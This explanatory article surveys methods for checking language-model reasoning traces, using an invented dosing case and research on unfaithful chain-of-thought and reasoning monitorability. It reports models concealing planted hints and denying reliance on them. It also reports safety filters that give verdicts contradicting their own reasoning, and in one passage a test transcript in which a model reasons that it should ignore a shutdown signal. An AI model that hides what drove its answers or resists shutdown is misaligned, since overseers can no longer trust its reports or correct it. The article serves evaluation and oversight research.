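# Checking the reasoning of language models in safety-critical analysis

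## What the checks examine and what each can show

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and analyse documents. Security teams use such models to search source code for vulnerabilities, researchers test them on diagnosis and treatment, and compliance staff use them to compare records with rules. In each case the model gives a conclusion, such as that a function is unsafe or a dose is right, and usually explains how it reached that conclusion. Researchers have proposed many ways to check the explanation, and these methods differ considerably in which errors they can detect.

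The account is normally a reasoning trace, the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. A step is one inference or claim within the trace. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, write a trace and its answer as ⟨s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, a⟩, where each step sᵢ builds on the earlier ones and a is the final answer. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, describe programs that split the text at every sentence or blank line and others that use a second language model to split it. Any check that scores steps one at a time depends on how the text is split.

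The model predicts the trace word by word, as it does the answer, so the trace can be wrong in any way that text can be. This makes it different from the log of an ordinary program, which records what the program did.

The reasoning matters because people have to act on the findings. A developer who learns that a program has a memory error still needs to know which line to change, and *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) warns that engineers who rely on invented logic may write broken patches. It also found flawed reasoning about as often behind correct security verdicts as behind incorrect ones. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) regraded a set of clinical calculations, giving credit only when the formula, the values taken from the patient's record, the arithmetic and the final answer were all right. The accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old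 model, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Part of the fall may come from stricter rounding, since the original grading accepted any number within 5% of the reference.

### Four questions about one dose

Consider an invented case. A patient's chart gives a weight of 60 kg, and the guideline supplied to the model sets a drug at 15 mg per kg per day, in three equal doses. A sound trace has four steps: the weight is 60 kg; the rule is 15 mg per kg per day in three doses; 60 × 15 = 900 mg per day; 900 ÷ 3 = 300 mg per dose. The answer is 300 mg three times a day. A checker can put four separate questions to this analysis:

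- Does each step follow from the earlier ones?
- Does the source support each step?
- Does the answer follow from the steps?
- Did the steps produce the answer?

Consistency is whether the steps agree with each other and with the final answer, judged from the text alone. Grounding is whether the source under analysis supports a step. Here the source is the chart and the guideline, but elsewhere it might be code or a regulation. Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier report that authors most commonly use "faithfulness" for agreement between a text and its source or earlier steps, and that others use it for a match with the model's internal process, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

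The same case can go wrong in five ways.

| Variant | What happens | Dose in the answer | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | The trace contains 60 × 15 = 960 | 320 mg | Does each step follow from the earlier ones? |
| Miscopied weight | The chart has 60 kg, the trace 66 kg | 330 mg | Does the source support each step? |
| Stray answer | The four steps are correct and end at 300 mg | 400 mg | Does the answer follow from the steps? |
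| Hint in the prompt | The prompt mentions that the ward usually gives 300 mg, and this alone fixes the answer | 300 mg | Did the steps produce the answer? |
| Outdated guideline | The current edition has lowered the rule to 10 mg per kg per day, but the model received the old one | 300 mg (should be 200 mg) | None |

A checker needs only the trace and the ability to multiply to find the arithmetic slip. Having a separate program do the calculation can also prevent it. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, observe that when a model recalls the rule, reads the note and calculates in a single step, a wrong formula or a small arithmetic error can corrupt the result unnoticed. In their system, the model only extracts the values, and a program computes the result. The system answered 86.73% of 1,100 test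 cases correctly, 24 percentage points more than the best result from prompting with one worked example. The remaining failures were mostly in reading the clinical notes and in the form of the output. Reading errors are expected to remain because a calculator given 66 kg returns 330 mg whether or not the weight is correct.

Every step after the miscopied weight follows correctly from 66 kg, so a checker without the chart has no basis for flagging the error. Omissions are even harder to detect. Suppose the chart also records kidney disease, for which the guideline halves the dose, but the trace never mentions it. The source supports every step in the trace, so a checker that goes through the trace line by line finds no error. To catch the omission, it has to start from the source and look for what the trace lacks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues list such missing constraints as a separate error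 type from misreading the request.

The stray answer can be caught without the chart. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) counts a transcript as consistent if a reader can trace a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer, and it explicitly excludes correctness. The answer of 400 mg fails that test, but the arithmetic slip would pass because its faulty steps do lead to 320 mg. A check on the link between reasoning and answer therefore covers only part of consistency, and buyers should ask which part a tool covers.

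Errors can also cancel out. If the trace uses a weight of 66 kg instead of 60 kg and then gives 66 × 15 as 900, the dose still comes out at the correct 300 mg, so comparing it with the answer key doesn't reveal either error. Checks on the individual steps find both.

The hint is different because nothing in the text is wrong. To expose it, someone has to run the model again under changed conditions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. Changing the weight from 60 kg to 80 kg, for example, should raise the dose to 400 mg. If the model still answers 300 mg, its answer probably did not depend on the written steps. The paper's intervention faithfulness rate is the share of such changes that have the expected effect, averaged over many cases. An analyst who has only a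 saved report cannot run this test, which is why Santano limits her method to checking consistency.

How much this should worry a clinician depends on how the trace is used. For this patient, 300 mg is the right dose under the guideline however the model arrived at it, and the clinician can confirm the sum by hand. The risk is in taking the trace as evidence of what the model will recommend for the next patient, who may weigh 45 kg. Conversely, Nwadike and colleagues point out that a trace may reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

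### When the source itself is out of date

The reasoning based on the outdated guideline passes all four checks. Its steps follow from one another, the chart and the supplied guideline support them, the answer follows from them, and they may well have produced it. None of the checks tests whether the source itself is correct.

Models can also introduce outdated guidance themselves. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 721 multiple-choice questions built from revisions of clinical guidelines. Each question offered both the current recommendation and a superseded one. Without a search tool, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation about 71% of the time and the superseded one about 15%. Supplying the new text helps but does not fully solve the problem. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving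 medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the earlier recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. Responses from the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected awareness of the revision in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in 77.9%.

If the current guideline is among the documents but the model applies the old number, a grounding check against the current text can catch the error. If the old guideline is the only source, someone has to check the source itself, for instance by its date or against an outside reference. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how confident rationales that cite evidence valid under earlier standards can make outdated recommendations harder to detect.

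### Measuring a check

Suppose that a hospital runs some check over 1,000 dosing analyses, 100 of which contain a real error. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of the items assigned to a class that belong in it, so one always has to name the class. Precision is 47% for flagged analyses, since 80 of the 170 contain an error, and 97.6% for passed analyses, since 810 of the 830 are sound. The pass rate is the share of all items that the check accepts, here 83%. On its own it is weak evidence of quality, since a check that accepted everything would have a pass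 rate of 100% and a recall of zero.

In this example, the check catches four errors in five, but a flag is still slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a real find because sound analyses outnumber faulty ones nine to one. If only 10 of the 1,000 analyses contained an error, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, a precision of about 7%. Precision measured on a test collection with many errors therefore does not apply where errors are rare.

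Published figures need care for other reasons too. Real errors with reliable labels are scarce, so researchers often test checks on seeded errors, which they insert on purpose. Hu and colleagues do this, and compute each check's false-positive rate on records that carry an error seeded for a different check. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a check responds to the right fault, but none of the records used is free of errors.

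The unit of counting also matters. For a trace of T steps, let vₜ be 1 if step t passes and 0 if it fails. Nwadike and colleagues define two rates, each averaged over all traces:

- step validity rate: (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T
- verified solution rate: v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T

In the trace with the arithmetic slip, three of the four steps pass, including the final division, because 320 follows from 960. The trace scores 0.75 on the step measure and 0 on the solution measure. Wang, Xia and colleagues use a stricter convention, in which a step is correct only if the step before it was correct. The final division then fails too, and the step score falls to 0.5.

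### From worked examples to labelled steps

Interest in these traces dates to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which showed that large models solve more problems if the prompt contains a few examples with the reasoning written out. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had led to correct answers on school-level word problems and found that two had reached them by coincidence. When they put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy fell to about the level of prompts without reasoning. This suggests that writing the steps first improves accuracy on average. It does not establish whether a particular trace shows the computation behind a particular answer, and Wei and colleagues left the full account of that computation as an open question.

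Lucky answers can be much more common than two in 50 on harder problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a later benchmark, ProcessBench, in which the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a model on human judgements of individual steps. They noted that grading by the final answer gives credit to solutions that reach it through incorrect reasoning.

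### A map of the mechanisms

A verifier is any program or model that passes or rejects a step, a trace or an answer. Many verifiers are judge models, which are language models prompted to do the checking. Others are trained scorers or conventional programs. Some verifiers work only after the model has put its reasoning into a suitable form. A structured record holds the reasoning in fixed, named fields instead of free prose. Formalization translates ordinary language into a logical language that a program can check, and a solver then decides whether the resulting formulas contradict or imply one another. Each mechanism is limited by its inputs. A solver given the wrong weight will apply its rules to that weight without error, as the calculator did.

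| Mechanism | Takes in | Returns | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of reasoning with answer | One finished transcript | A label, and in Santano's scanner the type of mismatch | Whether the answer follows from the steps |
| Intervention test | A model that one can run again, with a changed step or hint | Whether the answer changes as expected | Whether the steps produced the answer |
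| Comparison of repeated answers | Several answers to the same question or to related ones | The degree of agreement | None of the four directly; disagreement signals that some answer is wrong |
| Process reward model (a model trained to score each step) | The problem and the trace | A score for each step | Whether each step follows from the earlier ones |
| Judge model | Whatever text its prompt contains, with or without the source | A verdict, often with an explanation | Any question that the supplied text can settle |
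| Structured record with a checker | The completed fields and the source | A pass, or the faulty field and the type of error | Whether the source supports the steps, and whether they agree |
| Formalization with a solver | Steps, rules and answer as logical formulas | Contradiction, implication or neither | Whether steps and answer follow |

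## Comparing the written reasoning with the final answer

The simplest check on a finished analysis is to read the reasoning and see whether it leads to the answer. This is enough to catch the stray 400 mg in the dosing example. A judge model can run the same check on thousands of transcripts without an answer key.

The judge's task can be split into small parts. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, had GPT-5 extract the trace's conclusion, extract the final answer, and then compare the two. A transcript counted as consistent only if both were present and meant the same thing. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, also hid the question from their judge, which saw only the trace and the permitted answer letters. This is useful because a judge that sees the question may solve it and report its own solution as the trace's conclusion. They also gave GPT-4o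 100 traces that the judge had read as correct but that were followed by a wrong answer. GPT-4o extracted the same letter as the judge from 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one.

### Six kinds of mismatch

Extraction works well when the answer is a letter or a number. A treatment plan or a vulnerability report has no single value to compare, so the judge has to decide whether the final answer follows from the written reasoning. Santano wrote her scanner for this task and sorts mismatches into six kinds. The judge works down the list below and assigns the first label that fits. The dosing examples are invented.

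| Order | Condition | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is missing | Not applicable | The transcript stops after the reasoning |
| 2 | The text does not engage with the question | Absent reasoning | "The user wants a dose for a patient" |
| 3 | The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions | Contradictory reasoning | The trace calls the drug safe for this patient, then unsafe |
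| 4 | The reasoning is incoherent but not openly contradictory | Apparent confusion | Remarks on weight and tablets lead nowhere |
| 5 | The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer another | Reasoning reversal | The trace ends at 300 mg, the answer is 400 mg |
| 6 | The answer ignores a specific point in the reasoning | Reasoning abandonment | The trace notes kidney disease, the answer makes no allowance for it |
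| 7 | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | Perfunctory reasoning | "Dose depends on weight", then a full schedule |
| 8 | None of the above | Consistent | The trace ends at 300 mg, and so does the answer |

A trace may consider several options or express doubt and still be consistent, and a one-letter answer is fine if it follows from the reasoning. Santano fixed the order to stop the judge from choosing a familiar label, such as reversal, when a rarer one fits better.

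Santano tested the scanner with transcripts that DeepSeek V4 Pro had produced on InstrumentalEval, a set of scenarios that probe for self-preservation, power-seeking and deception. She left 15 consistent transcripts unchanged and altered the reasoning or the answer in 32 others to create a known kind of mismatch. In one of these, the model plays a warehouse robot and reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal, and Santano replaced its answer with one that accepts the shutdown. The test set of 60 also included eight transcripts to which the check does not apply and five borderline cases.

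| Judge model | Precision for flagged transcripts | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.39 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash also often failed to return its verdict in the required format, so Santano discarded it. She settled on Opus after adjusting the scanner many times on the same 60 transcripts used for the scores, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

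Opus never correctly identified contradictory reasoning. Only five transcripts tested this, and a judge that caught 30% of such cases would still miss all five about one time in six. Santano suggests that the category has unclear boundaries or that her altered examples were too subtle. Opus may also have flagged some of them under a different label.

The other rates by type are also rough, and several are impossible given the stated counts. Recall for reversals is 0.75, for example, but no whole number out of seven gives that rate. The same is true of 0.62 for the seven cases of abandonment and 0.83 for the five perfunctory traces. These figures would fit if each group had one more transcript, perhaps because borderline cases also count under their own types.

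Some labels are also open to dispute. In the published example of perfunctory reasoning, the trace is a single sentence repeating the assistant's role from the prompt, and the answer is an eight-part conference plan. A judge that followed the order strictly would label this absent reasoning, because that label covers restating the question.

### Rates in real evaluations

Santano then ran the scanner on unaltered transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. It flagged between 0% and 26% of them, depending on the model and the evaluation, although the 0% comes from an evaluation with one transcript per model. On MORU, a set of 100 open-ended questions about moral uncertainty, the rate was about 1% for DeepSeek and Gemini and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. On three sets of 100 multiple-choice questions from SAD, which tests what models know about themselves and their situation,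 the highest rates were 17% for DeepSeek, 26% for Gemini and 7% for gpt-oss-120b.

Santano attributes the difference between MORU and SAD to the answer format. When a prompt asks for a single letter, some models seem to cut their reasoning short or skip it, and the most common flags were for perfunctory and absent reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but MORU and SAD also differ in subject, and gpt-oss-120b shows the opposite pattern. Asking the same questions in both formats would be a better test.

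Missing records may account for part of the difference. In one flagged transcript, DeepSeek V4 Pro is asked whether it can carry a chess strategy from one conversation to another. It answers "No", and the reasoning field is blank. The scanner labelled this "absent reasoning" with high confidence, although its definition of that label requires text that fails to engage with the question. The model may have skipped its reasoning, or the software may not have recorded it. The procedure sets aside transcripts with missing answers but not those with missing reasoning. "Absent reasoning" made up most of DeepSeek's flags on two of the SAD sets, so some of those flags may reflect missing records.

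Another flagged transcript comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Santano received only a summary of the reasoning. The model had to say which stage of its own development a software configuration file came from. In the summary, it first favours pretraining and ends by favouring evaluation, but its answer is pretraining. The answer clearly contradicts the end of the summary, but the full reasoning may have returned to pretraining in a part the summary omits. Perfunctory reasoning was also the main flag in the set where Gemini reached 26%, and because the summaries are short, a judge cannot tell whether the reasoning itself was perfunctory. Auditors should therefore record whether each trace is complete, summarised or missing before they count mismatches.

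False alarms could also inflate the rates. Opus flagged none of the 15 consistent transcripts in the benchmark, but a judge with a false-positive rate of 10% would also flag none about one time in five. The 1% results on MORU suggest that false alarms are rare on open-ended answers, but they are weaker evidence about multiple-choice ones.

Mismatches can be much more common on tasks that are too hard for the model. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classifies 697 traces with wrong answers to problems that require counting. In 434 (62%), the visible reasoning did not yield the number that the model returned. In some traces, the model described the work without doing any arithmetic, and in others it endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began. The reasoning also contained no actual count for 30 of 80 correct answers on problems beyond the models'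 usual capacity.

### Which side is wrong

When the written reasoning and the final answer disagree, either could be wrong. Cao and colleagues studied models that interpret images, after training that rewarded correct final answers. Between 8% and 16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses were inconsistent, depending on the test. In general, when responses were inconsistent, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was inconsistent on every item of a visual puzzle test but still answered 51% correctly. Small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning, which the researchers counted as inconsistent.

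Li and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the answer is wrong but the reasoning may be right. They challenged a model up to eight times on questions it had answered correctly, without giving new evidence. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning trace still reached the right one in about half the cases (67 switches on general-knowledge questions and 40 on a harder set). With its reasoning mode off, the share was 13% to 15%. In one example, the user asks only "Are you sure?". In its trace, the model works through the options again and settles on C, but it then answers D.

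Automatically having the model rewrite its answer to match the trace is risky. When Li and colleagues tried this, 56% of the rewrites on the general-knowledge questions did harm and 13% corrected an error. They explain that a trace written under pressure often contains both the user's wrong suggestion and the right answer, and the rewrite can use either. A flag is therefore a reason to examine the analysis again.

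### Shorter and denser reasoning

Developers often shorten reasoning to save money, but shorter traces may match their final answers less well. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-disagreement as a trace that reaches one answer followed by a response that gives another. The smallest models tested, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, had self-disagreement scores above 0.3. The researchers computed these scores only on cases where the answer had already changed after they altered the setting or added a misleading cue, so the scores do not measure how often the models contradict themselves in ordinary use.

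The researchers then shortened the reasoning, either by inserting a statement that the thinking was finished or by limiting its length. With both methods, answers changed more often when the prompt changed, and models more often failed to mention a cue that had influenced them. Neither result measures self-disagreement, so the study doesn't show whether shortened traces contradict their answers more often. When a model skips the thinking stage, there is hardly any trace to compare with the answer. In at least one case, the judge counted an answer as changed only because the model had reached the length limit before answering.

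More elaborate reasoning does not guarantee consistency either. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran a version of the marshmallow test 84,540 times with eight models. At each of 20 steps, the model could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one. The researchers examined 13,780 traces from runs in which the model took the small reward. They counted a trace as contradictory if it contained both a phrase in favour of waiting and one in favour of claiming the reward. They also measured reasoning density, the number of words such as "because", "if" and "but" per 100 words.

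Contradictions rose unevenly with density, from 0.43% in the lowest quarter of traces to 1.54%, 1.15% and then 1.89% in the highest. The correlation was very weak (0.040, where 1 is perfect). This measure concerns density rather than length, although the abstract refers to longer deliberation.

Some of the link may also come from the measure itself. A sentence like "I should wait, but I'll eat it now" adds a reasoning word and counts as a contradiction, though it may only express a choice between two options. Differences between models could also contribute, since Devstral-Small-2505 had the highest contradiction rate, 4.6%, and one of the highest densities. The study is a reason not to treat elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability, but it is weak evidence that elaboration causes contradictions.

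### Safety filters that do not act on their reasoning

A safety filter is a model that decides whether a request or reply is harmful, and some filters write out their reasoning first. A verdict that contradicts this reasoning can let harmful material through. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that identify a violation in their reasoning but still give the verdict "safe", which it calls under-enforcement. In over-enforcement, a filter blocks content that it judged acceptable in its reasoning.

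Their judge gives two scores from 1 to 10. S_pg measures how well the reasoning applies the written safety policy, and S_de measures how well the verdict follows from the reasoning. The overall score is a weighted average:

S_pec = λ · S_pg + (1 − λ) · S_de

The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1. The average can hide the most important failure, a verdict that contradicts the reasoning. With λ at 0.5, reasoning that applies the policy perfectly (10) but is followed by the opposite verdict (2) scores 6, the same as a case that is mediocre on both counts. To detect under- and over-enforcement, the team therefore uses S_de alone and counts a failure when it falls below a threshold. S_de also partly measures the quality of the reasoning itself, because the judge is instructed to deduct points for missed types of harm and overlooked context.

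Wang, Chu and colleagues trained a filter to make its verdict match its reasoning, and report fewer failures of both kinds. On requests, the mean S_pec of the 7-billion-parameter version rose from about 8.0 to 9.4. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for harmful items, was 81.58, against 80.82 for the best earlier reasoning filter in the comparison. Another training method produced a higher consistency score, 9.65, but a lower F1 of 80.69, so better agreement between reasoning and verdict did not always bring better detection. A judge model assigned the consistency scores, and the team acknowledges that wider human validation would strengthen them.

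Agreement between the reasoning and the verdict may mean little if the reasoning doesn't influence the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that regenerating the reasoning almost never changed a filter's verdict, which suggests that the verdict was fixed before the reasoning was written. Checking for mismatches is still useful, because a reviewer who relies on mismatched reasoning would misunderstand what the filter did.

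### Coherent reasoning from a false premise

A trace can lead logically to its answer and still be wrong from the first line, as with the miscopied weight of 66 kg. In software security, Hu and colleagues found 103 safe functions that all six of their models wrongly called vulnerable. By their account, the models react to code that resembles a vulnerability and then invent a trace to justify the verdict. Because the invented trace supports the verdict, comparing the two does not reveal the error. The medical calculations that Wang, Xia and colleagues regraded include a response whose final value is correct but whose earlier steps contain several invented details.

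Asking a judge model for a broader review does not reliably solve the problem. A judge giving a free-form assessment missed 86.8% of the records in which Hu and colleagues had found errors with fixed, rule-based checks. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on traces with altered or deleted steps. The judges consistently rated traces with gaps as more complete than they were, and were much worse at locating an error than at detecting one. Amazon's *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that even frontier models do poorly as single judges of long traces. A panel of open-weight models that discussed their verdicts did significantly better, at 8% to 16% of the cost. Even a panel cannot catch a miscopied weight without access to the chart.

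## When the written reasoning is not what produced the answer

A reasoning trace can agree with both its answer and the chart yet have played no part in producing the answer. This happens, for example, when a remark about the ward determines the dose before the model writes its calculation. Researchers still often treat the trace, also called chain-of-thought (CoT), as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers did so.

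A saved transcript cannot show whether the written reasoning produced the answer. Experimenters therefore add a hint to the prompt, edit a reasoning step or cut the reasoning short, then run the model again to see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that models followed cues such as an expert's supposed opinion without mentioning them.

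*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added six kinds of hint to general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Young ran a similar test on 12 newer and older open-weight models with 498 questions. Hints in the text changed the answer to the wrong option 10,276 times. A judge model found that the trace openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also scored the traces by searching for keywords and sending unclear cases to a panel of three judges.

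| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

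The two columns differ most for the professor. The keyword search counted any trace that mentioned the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. Many traces apparently mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own finding. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. He suggests that more explicit hints, a looser criterion and changes to the model may explain the difference. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

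Most of these hints were deliberately wrong. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, undisclosed hints are most common when the answer is correct, which is when a reviewer has the least reason to check the reasoning.

Asking the model afterwards is no substitute for the experiment. In *Reasoning Models Will Sometimes Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden and Wanner (2026) asked models directly whether they had relied on hints, and Santano reports that the models still denied it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places the hint inside the trace, for example as an invented reason not to name Einstein, and then tests whether the model discloses it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful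 traces even on standard test questions with no hint added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argues differently for each.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace that omits the hint may only be incomplete, since no short text can record everything that happens in a large network. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more room to write also raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. The objection is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive, but it helps a reviewer less, because an incomplete trace still doesn't show that the hint influenced the answer.

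### Editing a step or cutting the trace short

A second group of experiments changes the reasoning trace instead of the prompt. Lanham and colleagues (2023) shortened, corrupted and reworded the traces of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, take a question the model answers correctly, edit one step of its reasoning, delete everything after that step and make the model continue. The model then follows the edited step to a wrong answer, ignores it or openly corrects it.

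With Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the edited trace led to wrong answers on 3.9% of school-level word problems, 22.3% of general-knowledge questions and 40.9% of hard reasoning tasks. On the word problems, the model returned to the right answer without writing a correction 94.5% of the time. The edits to the word problems were numerical and the others verbal, so Jia and Mu also tested the effect of swapping the edit types. Verbal edits misled the model on 6.5% of word problems, and numerical edits misled it on 64.5% of difficult arithmetic problems, which suggests that the task was the main cause of the difference.

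A model can also fail a hard question for reasons unrelated to the edit. Words from the edit reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong, which supports Jia and Mu's reading. But human annotators judged that the model had ignored the edit in 40% of one group of apparent failures on the hard tasks, so the 40.9% figure may be too high.

The results suggest that a trace is hard to make both reliable and informative. When a model ignores a false step, its answer is safer, but the step evidently did not determine that answer.

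Cutting the trace short shows when the model settles on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the final answer after each step. It often jumped in a single step well before the end of the trace, then stayed the same. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also found that nine open-weight models kept writing after the answer was fixed. According to *Reasoning Theater* (2026), models often have the answer to recall questions from the start, while on graduate-level science questions their accuracy rises gradually as they write. Later steps may still be worth reading, because a calculation that confirms the answer is a sound check even if it doesn't change the answer.

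No single experiment covers every way in which a trace can mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each test to a failure:

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Plant a hint and see whether the trace mentions it | The model justifies an answer that it had already fixed |
| Edit or remove steps and see whether performance drops | Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words do not describe the computation |
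| Reword the trace and see whether performance drops | The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see |

They recommend that developers publish results from all three kinds of test, and found that none of the three leading developers did so.

### A proposed score without an answer key

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 100 for reasoning on mathematical problems. The score combines step checks, edits and repeated answers, and needs no reference answer. It is calculated from four components, each between 0 and 1.

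- **Step validity, P.** A verifier estimates the probability qₜ that step t follows from the problem and the earlier steps. For T steps, P = ρ · (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T)^(1/T) + (1 − ρ) · min qₜ. The minimum stops one fatal error from disappearing in a long trace, and ρ sets its weight.
- **Support for the answer, S.** The verifier estimates the probability e that the whole trace implies the answer. The system then edits important steps one at a time, after recording how each edit should change the answer. If I is the average degree to which the answer moves as predicted, S = λ · e + (1 − λ) · I.
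- **Answer consensus, C.** The model solves the problem again, 16 times by default. C is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they split evenly.
- **Trace stability, D.** This is the average similarity of the traces that reach the most common answer.

The final score is 100 · P^a · S^b · C^c · D^d, where the exponents are weights that add up to 1. Because the components are multiplied together, a value near zero in any of them lowers the score.

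If the verifier gives the incorrect step in the dosing trace, 60 × 15 = 960, a probability of 0.05 and the other three steps 0.98 each, then P is about 0.26 with ρ at 0.5. If the other components are 0.9 and the weights are equal, the score is 66, compared with 74 for a simple average of the components. A trace with a plain arithmetic error therefore still gets a middling score, and whether it is accepted depends heavily on the threshold, which the team plans to set from expert labels.

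The editing test has two further weaknesses. Jia and Mu delete everything after the edited step, but Shukla and colleagues leave the other steps unchanged. If the weight is changed to 80 kg but the last line still gives 300 mg, a model reading the trace may just copy that line. The design also requires the reading model to come from a different family than the model that wrote the trace. This reduces shared errors, but the test then measures whether the text would lead another model to the answer and cannot show that it led the original model there. Shukla and colleagues state that their score, despite having "faithfulness" in its name, measures agreement within the transcript and not the model's private computation.

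Shukla and colleagues propose the score but report no results, either from the planned pilot on 100 problems or from the main study, in which experts are to label 2,400 responses. They estimate that the full procedure would use 12 to 25 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a single answer. The score needs at least two valid edits. If each proposed edit had a 55% chance of being valid, three attempts would fail to produce a score 42.5% of the time, and five attempts would fail 13.1% of the time.

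### Summaries and missing traces

Many customers cannot run these experiments in full because the provider withholds the full trace. A customer who sees only a summary can still plant a hint and see whether the answer changes, but cannot tell whether the full trace mentioned the hint and cannot edit the steps in it.

A summary of the reasoning can also mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes how summarising can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In a clinical case, the summary might leave out a passage expressing doubt about the interpretation of a laboratory value.

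Reviewers miss even more of the evidence when they see only the final answers. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short reply leaves little room for explanation. Access to the trace also depends on the model's settings. Santano had to drop GPT-5.4 from her study because it returned no reasoning by default, and other settings would have given her only a summary.

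Davies and Bearman explain that providers restrict access to raw reasoning traces because competitors could train their own models on them, and because the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They propose giving access to qualified outsiders such as government bodies and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw traces under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems.

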